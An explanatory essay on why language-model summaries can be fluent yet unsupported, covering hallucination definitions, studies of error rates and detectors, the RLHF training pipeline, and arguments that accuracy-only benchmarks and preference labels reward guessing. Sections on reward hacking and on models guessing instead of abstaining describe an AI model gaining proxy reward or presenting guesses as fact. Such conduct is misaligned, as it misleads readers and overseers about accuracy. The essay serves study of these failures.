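# Fluent but factually wrong summaries: hallucination, bias amplification, reward hacking or overfitting

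## How a summary can read well and be wrong

Large language models now write fluent summaries, but some of the statements in them have no basis in the source text. Researchers call these errors hallucination, bias amplification, reward hacking or overfitting. The terms come from different parts of machine learning, and researchers do not agree on which one fits a given error or what causes it.

An invented case will serve as an example. A local news article runs to three sentences:

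> Harwick town council met on Tuesday to decide whether to repair the public swimming pool. After two hours of debate, councillors approved 2 million pounds for the work by five votes to four. Building starts in March.

A language model condenses it to one:

> Harwick town council on Tuesday unanimously approved 3 million pounds to repair its public swimming pool, with building to start in March.

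The sentence is grammatical, and councils often approve things unanimously. Only a reader who has the article would notice that the sum is wrong and that four councillors voted against.

Comparing the summary with the article is enough to show hallucination, since the article supports neither the 3 million nor the unanimity. The other three failures need more evidence. To show bias amplification, someone would have to collect many council reports and find that their summaries leave out the losing side of a vote more often than the reports do. For reward hacking, the scoring system that stood in for human judgement would have to give the tidy unanimous version a higher mark than the accurate one, and training would have to have moved the model towards the higher mark. For overfitting, the model would have to get votes and sums right in its training articles and wrong in new ones, perhaps because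 the training articles were full of unanimous votes. More than one of the four failures can be present at once.

### Copying and rewriting

A summariser that could only copy whole sentences would not have made the council error. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) divides summarisation methods into extractive ones, which assemble a summary from passages of the source, and abstractive ones, which may use words and phrases that the source does not contain. Copying large chunks of text gives a summary a basic level of grammar and accuracy, but it rules out paraphrase, generalisation and the use of background knowledge, so a system has to be abstractive to write summaries as people do.

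When a system composes its own sentences, they can be grammatical and still be false. See and colleagues ran an early neural network on a news report in which Nigeria's newly elected president was confident of thwarting "criminals and others contributing to nigeria's instability". The network wrote that his administration was confident it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". To reduce such errors, they built a network that can, at each step, either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. Its output was much better, but one sentence places the president's fight against corruption "in the northeast part of nigeria". In the article, he will curb violence in the northeast, and the corruption is nationwide. See and colleagues describe this output as accurate but repetitive, which shows how easily a reader can miss a bad join between two copied fragments.

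More rewriting seems to bring more errors. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes an automatic check on summaries, had human raters judge grammar and faithfulness to the source separately, and they judged faithfulness only for sentences that made sense. Models trained on CNN/Daily Mail, a news collection whose summaries mostly copy the article's wording, were faithful significantly more often than models trained on XSum, a set of BBC articles, each with a single introductory sentence that a journalist wrote afresh. On XSum, two of the models made errors in more than half of their sentences. The raters also agreed less with each other on XSum, so the errors were probably harder to see. Grammar was worse on XSum too, but current models seldom make grammatical mistakes, so readers have lost that warning sign.

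### Why a likely sentence need not be true

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training adjusts the model to minimise the negative logarithm of that probability over its training texts (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In summarisation, the model learns to predict a reference summary written by a person.

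Suppose the reference summary of the council article contains the words "approved 2 million", and the model gives "approved" and "2" a probability of 0.5 each. The loss at each word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. But the remaining probability might be on "backed" instead of "approved", which would be harmless, and on "3" instead of "2", which would be a factual error. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that the objective does not distinguish important errors, such as making up a fact, from unimportant ones, such as the choice among synonyms. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) notes that a text inconsistent with its source can still have a reasonable likelihood.

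Next-word training encourages a model to take figures from the article, because doing so helps it predict the reference summaries. But training penalises a wrong figure no more than an unexpected verb. If the model fails to pick up the right number from the source, it can write a plausible wrong one just as easily.

### Faithful and factual

So far "wrong" has covered two things. A summary is faithful if the source document supports it, and factual if it is true in the world. Suppose that the Harwick article has the building date wrong, and that work really starts in May. Suppose also that the pool opened in 1974, which the article leaves out. Then all four combinations occur:

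| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| The article supports it (faithful) | "The council approved 2 million pounds." | "Building starts in March." |
| The article does not support it (unfaithful) | "The pool opened in 1974." | "The vote was unanimous." |

Hallucination, in the sense that Maynez and colleagues give it, is the whole bottom row: any span of a summary that the source does not support, whether it distorts the source or adds to it. Paraphrases do not count, nor does anything a reader could infer, so "nine councillors voted" would pass. Their own example of a true hallucination comes from a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article nowhere gives the year of the election. The journalist's reference summary has "2016", and so does the summary from one of the models, correctly. (The same model also renamed him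 "Zac Goldwin", and there was no such Conservative MP.)

Researchers disagree about whether the "2016" is a fault. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, but note that the field has no consensus. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that a summariser should report a source as written, even where the source is mistaken. They find that recent models silently alter mistaken claims. They distinguish this from hallucination because the content was there to report. On their view, a model that silently changed "March" to "May" would have failed, even though its reader would be better informed about the pool.

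### From pretraining to human preferences

The model that wrote the council summary was trained in several stages, and any of them could introduce an error. Stiennon and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built a version of this training pipeline specifically for summaries, so theirs is a convenient one to follow.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, such as 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia. It gets most of its fluency from this stage, along with its parametric knowledge, the information stored in its weights. That would include the fact that "approved" often follows "unanimously" in reports about councils.

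Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same kind of loss on a narrower set of data. Stiennon and colleagues used about 123,000 Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. The model learns to imitate these reference summaries, including the poor ones. If the references contain details that their sources lack, as the BBC journalist's did, the model is trained to add such details.

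Next comes the reward model, which learns to predict human preferences. Paid labellers read a post and two summaries of it and chose the better, and the project gathered about 65,000 such comparisons. The instructions listed what makes a summary good, with more weight for the items nearer the top: essence came first, then clarity, then accuracy, with purpose, concision and style below. Stiennon and colleagues then took a copy of the SFT model, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to minimise

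loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

averaged over all the comparisons. Here x is the source document, y⁺ is the summary that the labeller preferred and y⁻ the one that the labeller rejected. The score that the reward model gives to summary y of document x is r(x, y). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns a difference in scores into a probability, namely the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer y⁺. If the two scores are 1.2 and 0.2, that chance is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. Had the labeller chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.31.

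Only the difference between scores matters here, and accuracy affects a score only to the extent that it affected the labellers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate coherence and accuracy separately, each from 1 to 7, when they evaluated their finished models. By those rubrics the Harwick summary would earn a 7 for coherence and at most a 4 for accuracy, since it contradicts its source on important points. The comparisons used to train a reward model don't separate these qualities, because labellers make only one overall choice for each pair.

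The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) proper. The language model, now called the policy, starts as a copy of the SFT model. It writes a summary, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ policy(y | x) / SFT(y | x) ]

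where policy(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to summary y for document x, SFT(y | x) is the probability that the SFT model gives to the same summary, log is the natural logarithm, and β is a positive number that the developers choose. The term after the minus sign is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of output. It also holds the policy near the sort of text on which the reward model had its training, where its scores are more trustworthy.

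Suppose the reward model gives an accurate summary of the Harwick article a score of 1.0 and the smooth, wrong one 1.6. (Both scores are invented; whether real reward models favour such errors is an empirical matter.) Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the SFT model to write the wrong summary, the penalty is 0.05 × ln 20, or 0.15, and R is 1.45. This is still higher than the accurate summary's R, which is 1.0 if its probability has not changed. The penalty would cancel the advantage of 0.6 only when the wrong summary had become e^12, or about 163,000, times as likely. Because the probability of a summary is a product over its tokens, a 40-token summary reaches that factor if the probability of each token rises by 35%. The two final policies of Stiennon and colleagues had moved further than this, with an average log ratio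 of 18 for the smaller model and 14 for the larger. With β at 0.5, the penalty would have cancelled the same advantage at a factor of 3.3. A small β therefore lets the policy move far from the SFT model to raise its reward, even where the reward model is wrong.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of that name (DPO), which optimises the same penalised objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy directly on the pairs, making preferred outputs more probable relative to rejected ones. Zahraei and colleagues compared successive versions of the open models Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, in which DPO comes between supervised fine-tuning and a further round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

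### Four labels

Writers use the four terms loosely, even within a single paper. Stiennon and colleagues write in a caption that optimising against the reward model "eventually overfits", but in the text beside it they call the same decline over-optimisation, meaning that the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. The terms are distinct when defined more narrowly.

A hallucination is content in a summary that the source document does not support, whether or not it is true. Bias amplification is a skew between groups or viewpoints that is larger in a model's output than in a stated baseline. In an image-labelling example from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), women are the cooks in 66% of the training cases and 84% of the model's predictions. Reward hacking is gaining proxy reward (the score that training maximises) without improving the quality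 the designers want, or while making it worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. Overfitting is doing better on training examples while doing worse, by the same measure, on new examples of the same task.

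## The view that hallucination describes the text, whatever caused it

Anyone with the Harwick article and its summary can find the hallucinations without knowing which company built the model, what texts it was trained on or whether a reward model ever scored its output. This is the main argument for using "hallucination" only to describe how a summary relates to its source. Similarly, a doctor can see a fracture on an X-ray without knowing how the patient fell.

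A label that depended on training would be useless to most readers, because the companies that sell the leading models publish little about their training data or reward models. A descriptive label also applies to human writers, so researchers can compare them with machines by the same standard. Researchers also need a descriptive label to test theories about causes. To find out whether preference training makes summaries less accurate, for example, they have to count the errors before and after that training. If the definition of an error already mentioned preference training, the count could not test the theory.

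The drawback of this view is that the label doesn't explain what caused the error. A newspaper that finds hallucinations in 5% of its summaries still has to work out whether to change the model, the prompt or the length limit.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

Maynez and colleagues sort hallucinations by where their material comes from. An intrinsic hallucination rearranges material from the source into a claim that isn't in the source. In one example, an article on the London mayoral race names Sadiq Khan as Zac Goldsmith's likely Labour rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One model called Khan the "former London mayor". The article mentions Khan and the office of mayor, but nothing in it suggests that he had held that office.

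An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the source lacks. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) quotes an article reporting that the UN General Assembly re-elected Ban Ki-moon as Secretary-General on 21 June 2011. The pretrained model BART wrote that he "was elected for a second term in 2007", a year that does not appear in the article. Ban's first term began in 2007, so the model probably drew the date from its parametric knowledge and attached it to the wrong election.

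*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò and colleagues, 2025) cites a different definition, under which intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source and extrinsic ones can't be verified from it. The two definitions usually agree, but they classify "2007" differently. It is intrinsic under this definition because it contradicts the article, and extrinsic under the other because the date comes from outside the article. The same is true of Harwick's 3 million pounds. A claim that the pool opened in 1974 would be extrinsic under both.

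Neither definition accounts for how much an error matters. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of human-labeled summaries by modern language models, classifies unsupported content as benign, questionable or unwanted, and divides the unwanted kind into intrinsic and extrinsic. Annotators gave the label "benign" to a summary that introduced Albert Lawrence Brooks as "an American actor, filmmaker, author, and comedian", and "questionable" to one that used "is currently conducting" for a past event on a Scottish road. A third summary muddled the dates of the actress Sheryl Lee's roles, which they labeled unwanted and intrinsic.

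Overstatement is harder to classify. Inside Higher Ed's *AI Research Summaries “Exaggerate Findings,” Study Warns* (2025) reports that Dutch and British researchers checked almost 5,000 machine summaries of 200 journal abstracts and 100 full articles for conclusions broader than the original ones. One summary changed the finding that a diabetes drug was "better than placebo" into an endorsement of an "effective and safe treatment". A drug can beat a placebo and still have dangerous side effects, so "safe" is a hallucination if the paper gave no other grounds for it. Yet a hurried checker would miss it because the sentence contains no wrong name or number. Summaries by models from 2023 were about 2.6 times as likely as the original abstracts to generalise in this way, and those by ChatGPT-4o, from 2024, were nine times as likely. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made such generalisations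 roughly twice as likely.

### Counting hallucinations in BBC summaries

Maynez and colleagues, then at Google Research, were among the first to count hallucinations on a large scale. They used XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles with one-sentence introductions. Each system trained on 90% of the articles, and the researchers drew 500 at random from a part held back for testing.

Four systems summarised each article. The oldest was See and colleagues' network, which can copy words from the source. Another was a convolutional network, which processes text in overlapping windows and also received information about the article's topics. The other two were transformers, the design behind today's language models. One started from random weights and learned only from the BBC data, while the other started from the weights of BERT, a model already trained on a large body of general text. A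 fifth system, an early GPT model, scored so badly on automatic measures that the researchers left it out of the human evaluation.

Including the journalists' own introductions, there were 2,500 pairs of article and summary. Three trained annotators read every pair and marked each unsupported span as intrinsic or extrinsic, with strict instructions to ignore writing quality. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common. In another round, annotators could use Wikipedia and Google Search to judge whether the hallucinated summaries were nevertheless true.

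| Writer | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying network | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% | 26.9% |
| Transformer, random start | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% | 25.3% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC journalists | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% | not checked |

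All four systems hallucinated in more than 70% of their summaries, and so did the journalists. The journalists' rate is probably this high because a BBC introduction is part of the story. It often gives a first name, a date or a place that the rest of the article takes for granted, and XSum treats only the rest as the source. Chen and colleagues later checked the same 500 introductions and found unsupported names and other entities in 35.9% of them and unsupported numbers in 18.2%. Counting hallucinations doesn't show whether the journalists' summaries caused the models to hallucinate.

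The journalists' hallucinations differed in kind from the machines'. The journalists seldom distorted what the article said, and their distortions were often harmless. If an article mentions Barack Obama and, separately, the office of the president, a journalist may write "President Obama", which the annotators would mark as an intrinsic hallucination. The systems had more than twice the journalists' rate of intrinsic hallucinations, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to poor understanding of the document as a whole. The copying network had the highest rate, although it added the least outside information. Its mistake about the Nigerian president's fight against corruption was of this kind.

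### Unsupported but true

Maynez and colleagues write in their introduction that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, and later say the same of all the pretrained transformer's hallucinations. Their percentages support that figure better for the four systems combined than for the pretrained transformer alone. About 7% of hallucinated summaries from the four systems were true, but nearly 11% of the pretrained transformer's were, which leaves slightly under 90% erroneous.

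The test for truth was also strict. All three annotators had to accept the whole summary as true, so a sentence that added a correct year and an invented name counted as erroneous. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2022), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, judged names and other entities one by one and found that much of the unsupported content was true. The two findings are compatible because the first counts whole sentences and the second counts individual entities. For the same reason, the 90% is not the share of added facts that are false.

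Treating every unsupported detail as a mistake can introduce new errors. Chen and colleagues built a program that found names and numbers in a summary that were missing from the article and replaced each with one of the same type from the article. A trained classifier then chose among the possible versions. The program altered 13.3% of BART's summaries. In the 95 altered summaries that experts examined, the share of faithful summaries rose from 23.8% to 59.5% and extrinsic hallucinations fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic hallucinations rose from 1.7% to 29.1%.

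One of BART's summaries said that Helmut Kohl, the former German chancellor, had died at 87. This was true, but the article did not give his age. The editing program changed it to 39, a number that did appear in the article. Another summary correctly counted three fugitives, but the article never used the word "three", and the program changed the number to two. A strict test of faithfulness is still useful to a reader who wants to know what the article says, but it is a poor guide to editing unless the editor also asks whether the detail is true or whether a reader could have inferred it.

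### How automatic detectors work

Human annotation is slow, so researchers have tried to automate the comparison. A detector usually begins by splitting the summary into claims that each make sense alone. The Harwick sentence yields at least four: the council approved the repair on Tuesday, the vote was unanimous, the sum was 3 million pounds, and building starts in March. Without this step, a sentence with two right details and two wrong ones would get a single verdict. However, splitting can drop a qualification and change the claim, as when "the drug helped patients under 40" becomes "the drug helped patients".

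If the source is long, such as a patient's record, the detector next searches it for passages relevant to each claim. It then checks whether those passages support the claim. There are three common methods for doing this.

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Given the Harwick article and "the vote was unanimous", it should output "contradiction", because the article gives the vote as five to four. Given the same article and "the pool opened in 1974", it should output "neither".

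The question-answering method, which *FEQA* uses, turns the summary into questions and looks for their answers in the source. A program might generate the question "How much did the council approve?" from the Harwick summary, with the expected answer "3 million pounds". A second program looks for the answer in the article and finds "2 million pounds", and the mismatch counts against the summary.

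The newest method asks a large language model whether the source supports the claim, and often asks for a reason as well. The model can handle paraphrase and simple inferences, such as concluding from a five-to-four vote that nine councillors voted. But it can misread the source in the same way as the model it is checking, because both are language models.

The last step is to turn the verdicts into a rate. Some researchers divide the number of unsupported claims by the total number of claims, and others report the share of summaries that contain at least one unsupported claim.

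Early detectors made many mistakes. Maynez and colleagues compared several with their annotators' judgements of faithfulness, using a rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement in ordering and 0 for none. Their entailment model scored 0.43. ROUGE-1, a standard measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, scored 0.20, and a question-answering method scored 0.04. The question-answering method passed a system's statement that a coal mine "has collapsed as a result of the loss of a coal mine", because it generated a question about what type of mine had collapsed and found the answer, "coal", in the article.

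*FEQA* was similarly insensitive to the repairs that Chen and colleagues made. The share of questions with matching answers rose only from 22.5% to 25.6%, while experts who read a sample of the same repairs counted more than twice as many faithful summaries as before. Of the summaries that the repair program's classifier flagged as hallucinated, 80 to 88% were, depending on which of the four BBC systems had written them. But it missed between 38 and 62% of the hallucinated summaries. It missed most among those of the pretrained transformer, whose errors less often involved a name or a number. A detector that looks for one kind of error can therefore become less useful as models improve and start to make other kinds.

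### Recent rates

Several recent figures come from hospitals, where clinicians can check a summary against the patient's record. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes how Bodanki and colleagues studied a tool that summarises records in a group of seven hospitals. The researchers collected 706 of its summaries and used 30 to develop an automatic detector and 5 to test it. They then ran the detector on the remaining 671 summaries, which contained 40,452 claims. It flagged 11.79% of the claims, or about seven per summary.

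On the 5 test summaries, the detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of 295 claims, or all but nine. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because if about 12% of claims are hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would agree with the physicians 88% of the time. At that rate, the 295 claims would include only about 35 hallucinations, so nine mistakes is a lot. The tool also drew on only 5.8% of the available notes on average, so a claim with no support in those notes might have support in the others.

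*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians read the text themselves and found far fewer errors. The clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences of machine-written clinical notes from 18 experimental set-ups and found hallucinations in 1.47%. They considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care.

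The difference between 11.79% and 1.47% is partly one of units, since a sentence can hold several claims. A low rate per sentence can also mean a much higher rate per document. If errors fell independently at 1.47% per sentence, about a quarter of 20-sentence notes would contain at least one. Maynez and colleagues counted whole summaries, so their 73 to 79% is not directly comparable with either figure, and their systems date from 2020 and earlier.

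Some studies avoid the problem by comparing AI with physicians on the same patients. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital and found no significant difference in correctness, but both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. The AI did less well in a pilot on 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. Junior doctors edited the AI drafts less than physicians' drafts, but senior doctors then flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. The two hospitals had different tools and patients, so the results do not contradict each other.

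The highest recent error rates come from video summaries. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Kohno et al. (2026) had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise two 25-second animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Each model summarised each clip five times, for a total of 20 summaries. All of them contained errors, between 7 and 21 each according to TecnoAndroid's *Riassunti IA, ChatGPT e Gemini riscrivono i ricordi di chi legge*. Twelve of the 20 included something that did not happen in the clip, such as reckless manoeuvres or extra vehicles.

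Twenty summaries of two similar clips are too few to estimate a general rate, and video seems to be a hard case. *Can LLMs Create Legally Relevant Summaries and Analyses of Videos?* (2025) found that summaries were better when a video had a voice-over or on-screen text. On dash-cam footage, where the camera was moving, the model seemed unable to follow the sequence of events and made up what happened. Models that do well on written articles may therefore do badly on video, and results on one may not predict results on the other.

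The worst failure in the animated clips was an omission rather than a hallucination, as 19 of the 20 summaries left out the collision. A summary that mentions a red car, a junction and a pedestrian but no impact may contain only claims the source supports, in which case a detector that checks it claim by claim would pass it. Asgari and colleagues counted omissions separately and found more omissions (3.45%) than hallucinations. The Harwick summary would also have misled readers if it had said only that the council approved the repair and left out the four votes against.

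Kohno and his co-authors also tested how such errors affect people who have seen the source. Participants watched a clip and, a day or two later, read a ChatGPT summary that either named the right road sign or swapped it for another. Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories* reports that the analysis included 328 people. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% remembered the sign correctly, against 44.8% of those who read the misleading one. Knowing that a machine had written the text made no significant difference. These scores measure human memory, not how often models err, but they qualify the claim that anyone can spot a hallucination, because people do so much less reliably from memory than with the source at hand.

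### Conflicting definitions

Researchers often disagree about what hallucination describes, though they ought to agree if the term is a plain description. Schmidtová and colleagues surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from 2019 to 2024. Five gave no definition. For 11 papers, the surveyors could not tell what the annotators had compared the output with, and 27 reported no measure of agreement between annotators. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, does not combine the numbers, partly because the definitions differed.

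Medical writers often define hallucination by whether the text is false. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation of software that drafts notes from recorded consultations, describes a hallucination as text that is incorrect, misleading or fabricated but presented as true. In its survey, 47% of staff reported encountering hallucinations, but this is a share of people and can't be compared with a rate for texts. Under a definition based on falsity, a correct remark that the Harwick pool opened in 1974 would not be a hallucination, though Maynez and colleagues would count it as one.

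The choice of definition can change a result even when the data stay the same. In the video study, the researchers counted only invented additions as hallucinations and found them in 60% of the summaries. They classed misdescriptions separately as inaccuracies, and found them in secondary details, such as billboards, in 90% of the summaries. Maynez and colleagues would count a misdescribed billboard as an intrinsic hallucination, so by their definition the rate for the same 20 summaries would be at least 90%. The definition also affects which of the two models ranks higher. Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů* reports invented additions in 70% of ChatGPT's summaries and 50% of Gemini's, but critical inaccuracies in 30% of ChatGPT's and all of Gemini's.

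This is a serious objection to most comparisons between published rates, but a weaker one to the descriptive view. Summarisation was the most common task in the survey, with 31 of the 64 evaluations, and across all tasks researchers most often judged hallucination by faithfulness to the source. Only seven papers checked the output against outside knowledge. So hallucination has a usual meaning in summarisation, and researchers who use the word differently can say so.

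### Whether the word misleads

Another objection is to the word itself, because a person who hallucinates perceives something that is not there, and a language model that writes "unanimously" has not perceived anything. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false memories that a patient produces without meaning to deceive. It fits the fluency of the errors better and doesn't suggest faulty senses. But it implies a fault of memory, which suits Ban Ki-moon's "2007" and poorly fits a model that was given the right figure and wrote another. Schmidtová and colleagues treat the two words as alternatives and searched for both.

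Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, propose the harsher term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for speech that is indifferent to the truth, unlike a lie, which is told to hide it. In their view, "hallucination" wrongly suggests that a model is normally trying to report the world and sometimes slips. The same process produces both true and false sentences, and its purpose is to produce text that looks right.

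Their argument, however, is about the system that writes the text, so "bullshit" cannot replace "hallucination" as a description of the text itself. If a model is indifferent to truth, it is indifferent both when it reports the vote correctly and when it calls the vote unanimous, so "bullshit" applies to both summaries. An editor choosing which one to print still needs a term that distinguishes them. "Unsupported content" would serve, and using it would not change any of the figures from Maynez and colleagues. Comparing the summary with the article cannot show whether a model has any regard for the truth, because that depends on what happens inside the model, such as whether it had registered the five-to-four vote before it wrote "unanimously".

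## The view that models guess because training and tests reward guessing

Developers train a language model to raise a score, and that score may favour a guess over an admission of ignorance. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare models to students who bluff in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. On their account, there are facts a model cannot learn from pretraining, and the tests developers use to judge it give no credit for answering "I don't know". They define "hallucination" as a plausible but false statement about the world, so their argument needs some adjustment before it applies to summaries.

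### Facts that a model cannot learn

The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Such models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. No pattern links a person's name to a date of birth, so a model cannot work out a birthday that was missing from its training text.

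To write only true statements, a model must in effect be able to tell true statements from false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem. Take all the plausible statements on some subject, of which V are valid and E are errors. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. The model takes the test by marking a statement "valid" if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Then

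error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

where δ is the difference between two shares: the share of real text that lies above the 1/E threshold and the share of the model's own output that does.

The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights errors. Errors make up half of the test, so each one has a weight of 1/(2E), but a model that marks an error "valid" writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, which is more than twice that weight. Marking valid statements "invalid" is also linked to writing errors. If δ is small, the model writes improbable statements about as often as they occur in real text, and since it gives the valid ones too little probability, errors make up the rest.

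δ is a weak measure of calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if a model wrote its high-probability statements too often or too seldom, rescaling their probabilities would lower the training loss.

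For a birthday that never occurs in the training data, the model can only guess on the test. Its error rate is close to one half there, and therefore close to 1 in writing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had already shown how to estimate how many birthdays are missing. It uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new.

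Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 100 million times, and 20 million of those mentions concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. About 20% of any further mentions would then concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. A model that imitates the text will write about such people equally often, and it will have to invent the dates. The 2025 version of the bound, which holds with 99% probability, is

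error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of facts that appear once, W is the number of wrong answers to each question and N is the number of training examples. With s = 0.2, W = 364 and N = 100 million, the error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or 18% minus δ. With only 100,000 mentions, the third term would be 0.33 and the bound would guarantee nothing.

The result holds even if the training text contains no errors and many admissions of ignorance. But it covers only arbitrary facts. Most country capitals appear many times, so s is zero and the bound is uninformative. Models do rarely get capitals wrong. Books and articles also tend to appear repeatedly, in catalogues, CVs and bibliographies, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala concluded that those errors were not statistically necessary and suggested limited model capacity as a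 possible cause.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination. Its coefficients varied greatly with the model and the data, so they treat the relationship as a qualitative guide. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in Kalai and Vempala's framework a fact is whatever the source of the training text can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. Kalai and colleagues reply that their own lower bound applies both under this definition and when a fact means a true statement, because a false statement cannot appear in training text that is entirely true.

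Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would be a poor predictor of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, says that models can abstain when uncertain. The second half of the argument is an attempt to explain why they still so often guess instead, even after further training.

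### Why a guess scores better than an admission

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer, and a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing has an expected score of 0.3, while "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing would still be the better choice at 1% confidence. If the test deducts 1 point for a wrong answer, guessing at 30% confidence has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model does better to abstain.

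In general, with a penalty of L points for an error, guessing pays only if the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed to guess | Expected score of a guess at 30% | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine of them graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose adding penalties for errors to these tests and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can be cautious when the penalty is high and guess when there is none. They argue that adding more specialised hallucination tests would not be enough while the best-known rankings still reward guesses.

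Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they do not. Percentages calculated from the published scores show that GPT-5 gave 49% correct and 44% wrong answers without the safeguard, and 42% correct and 14% wrong with it. The safeguard therefore cut its errors by two-thirds but would have lowered its place in a ranking by accuracy. Both errors and accuracy also fell in the other three models.

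Without the safeguard, stating a penalty of 1 point in the question raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. The models could evidently guess less when told to. But at stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better to abstain on every question. Even with the penalty stated, they either misjudged their chances of being right or failed to act on that judgment.

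The experiment shows how ranking by accuracy could discourage a developer from adopting a safeguard, but not how often that has happened. Kalai and colleagues say that developers use benchmark scores to select data, model designs and training methods. This is plausible, but in one of their own examples, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the earlier o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors than o4-mini, which answered almost every question and got over three-quarters wrong.

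### How preference training could teach guessing

The benchmark survey did not cover the human comparisons used in RLHF, but these can also reward guessing. Suppose a labeller compares "I don't know" with an answer that gives a specific date, and the date has a 30% chance of being right. Assume that she prefers the date unless she notices that it is wrong. If labellers miss half of the wrong dates, the guess wins 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 65%, of the comparisons. It wins a majority whenever they miss more than two in seven of the wrong dates.

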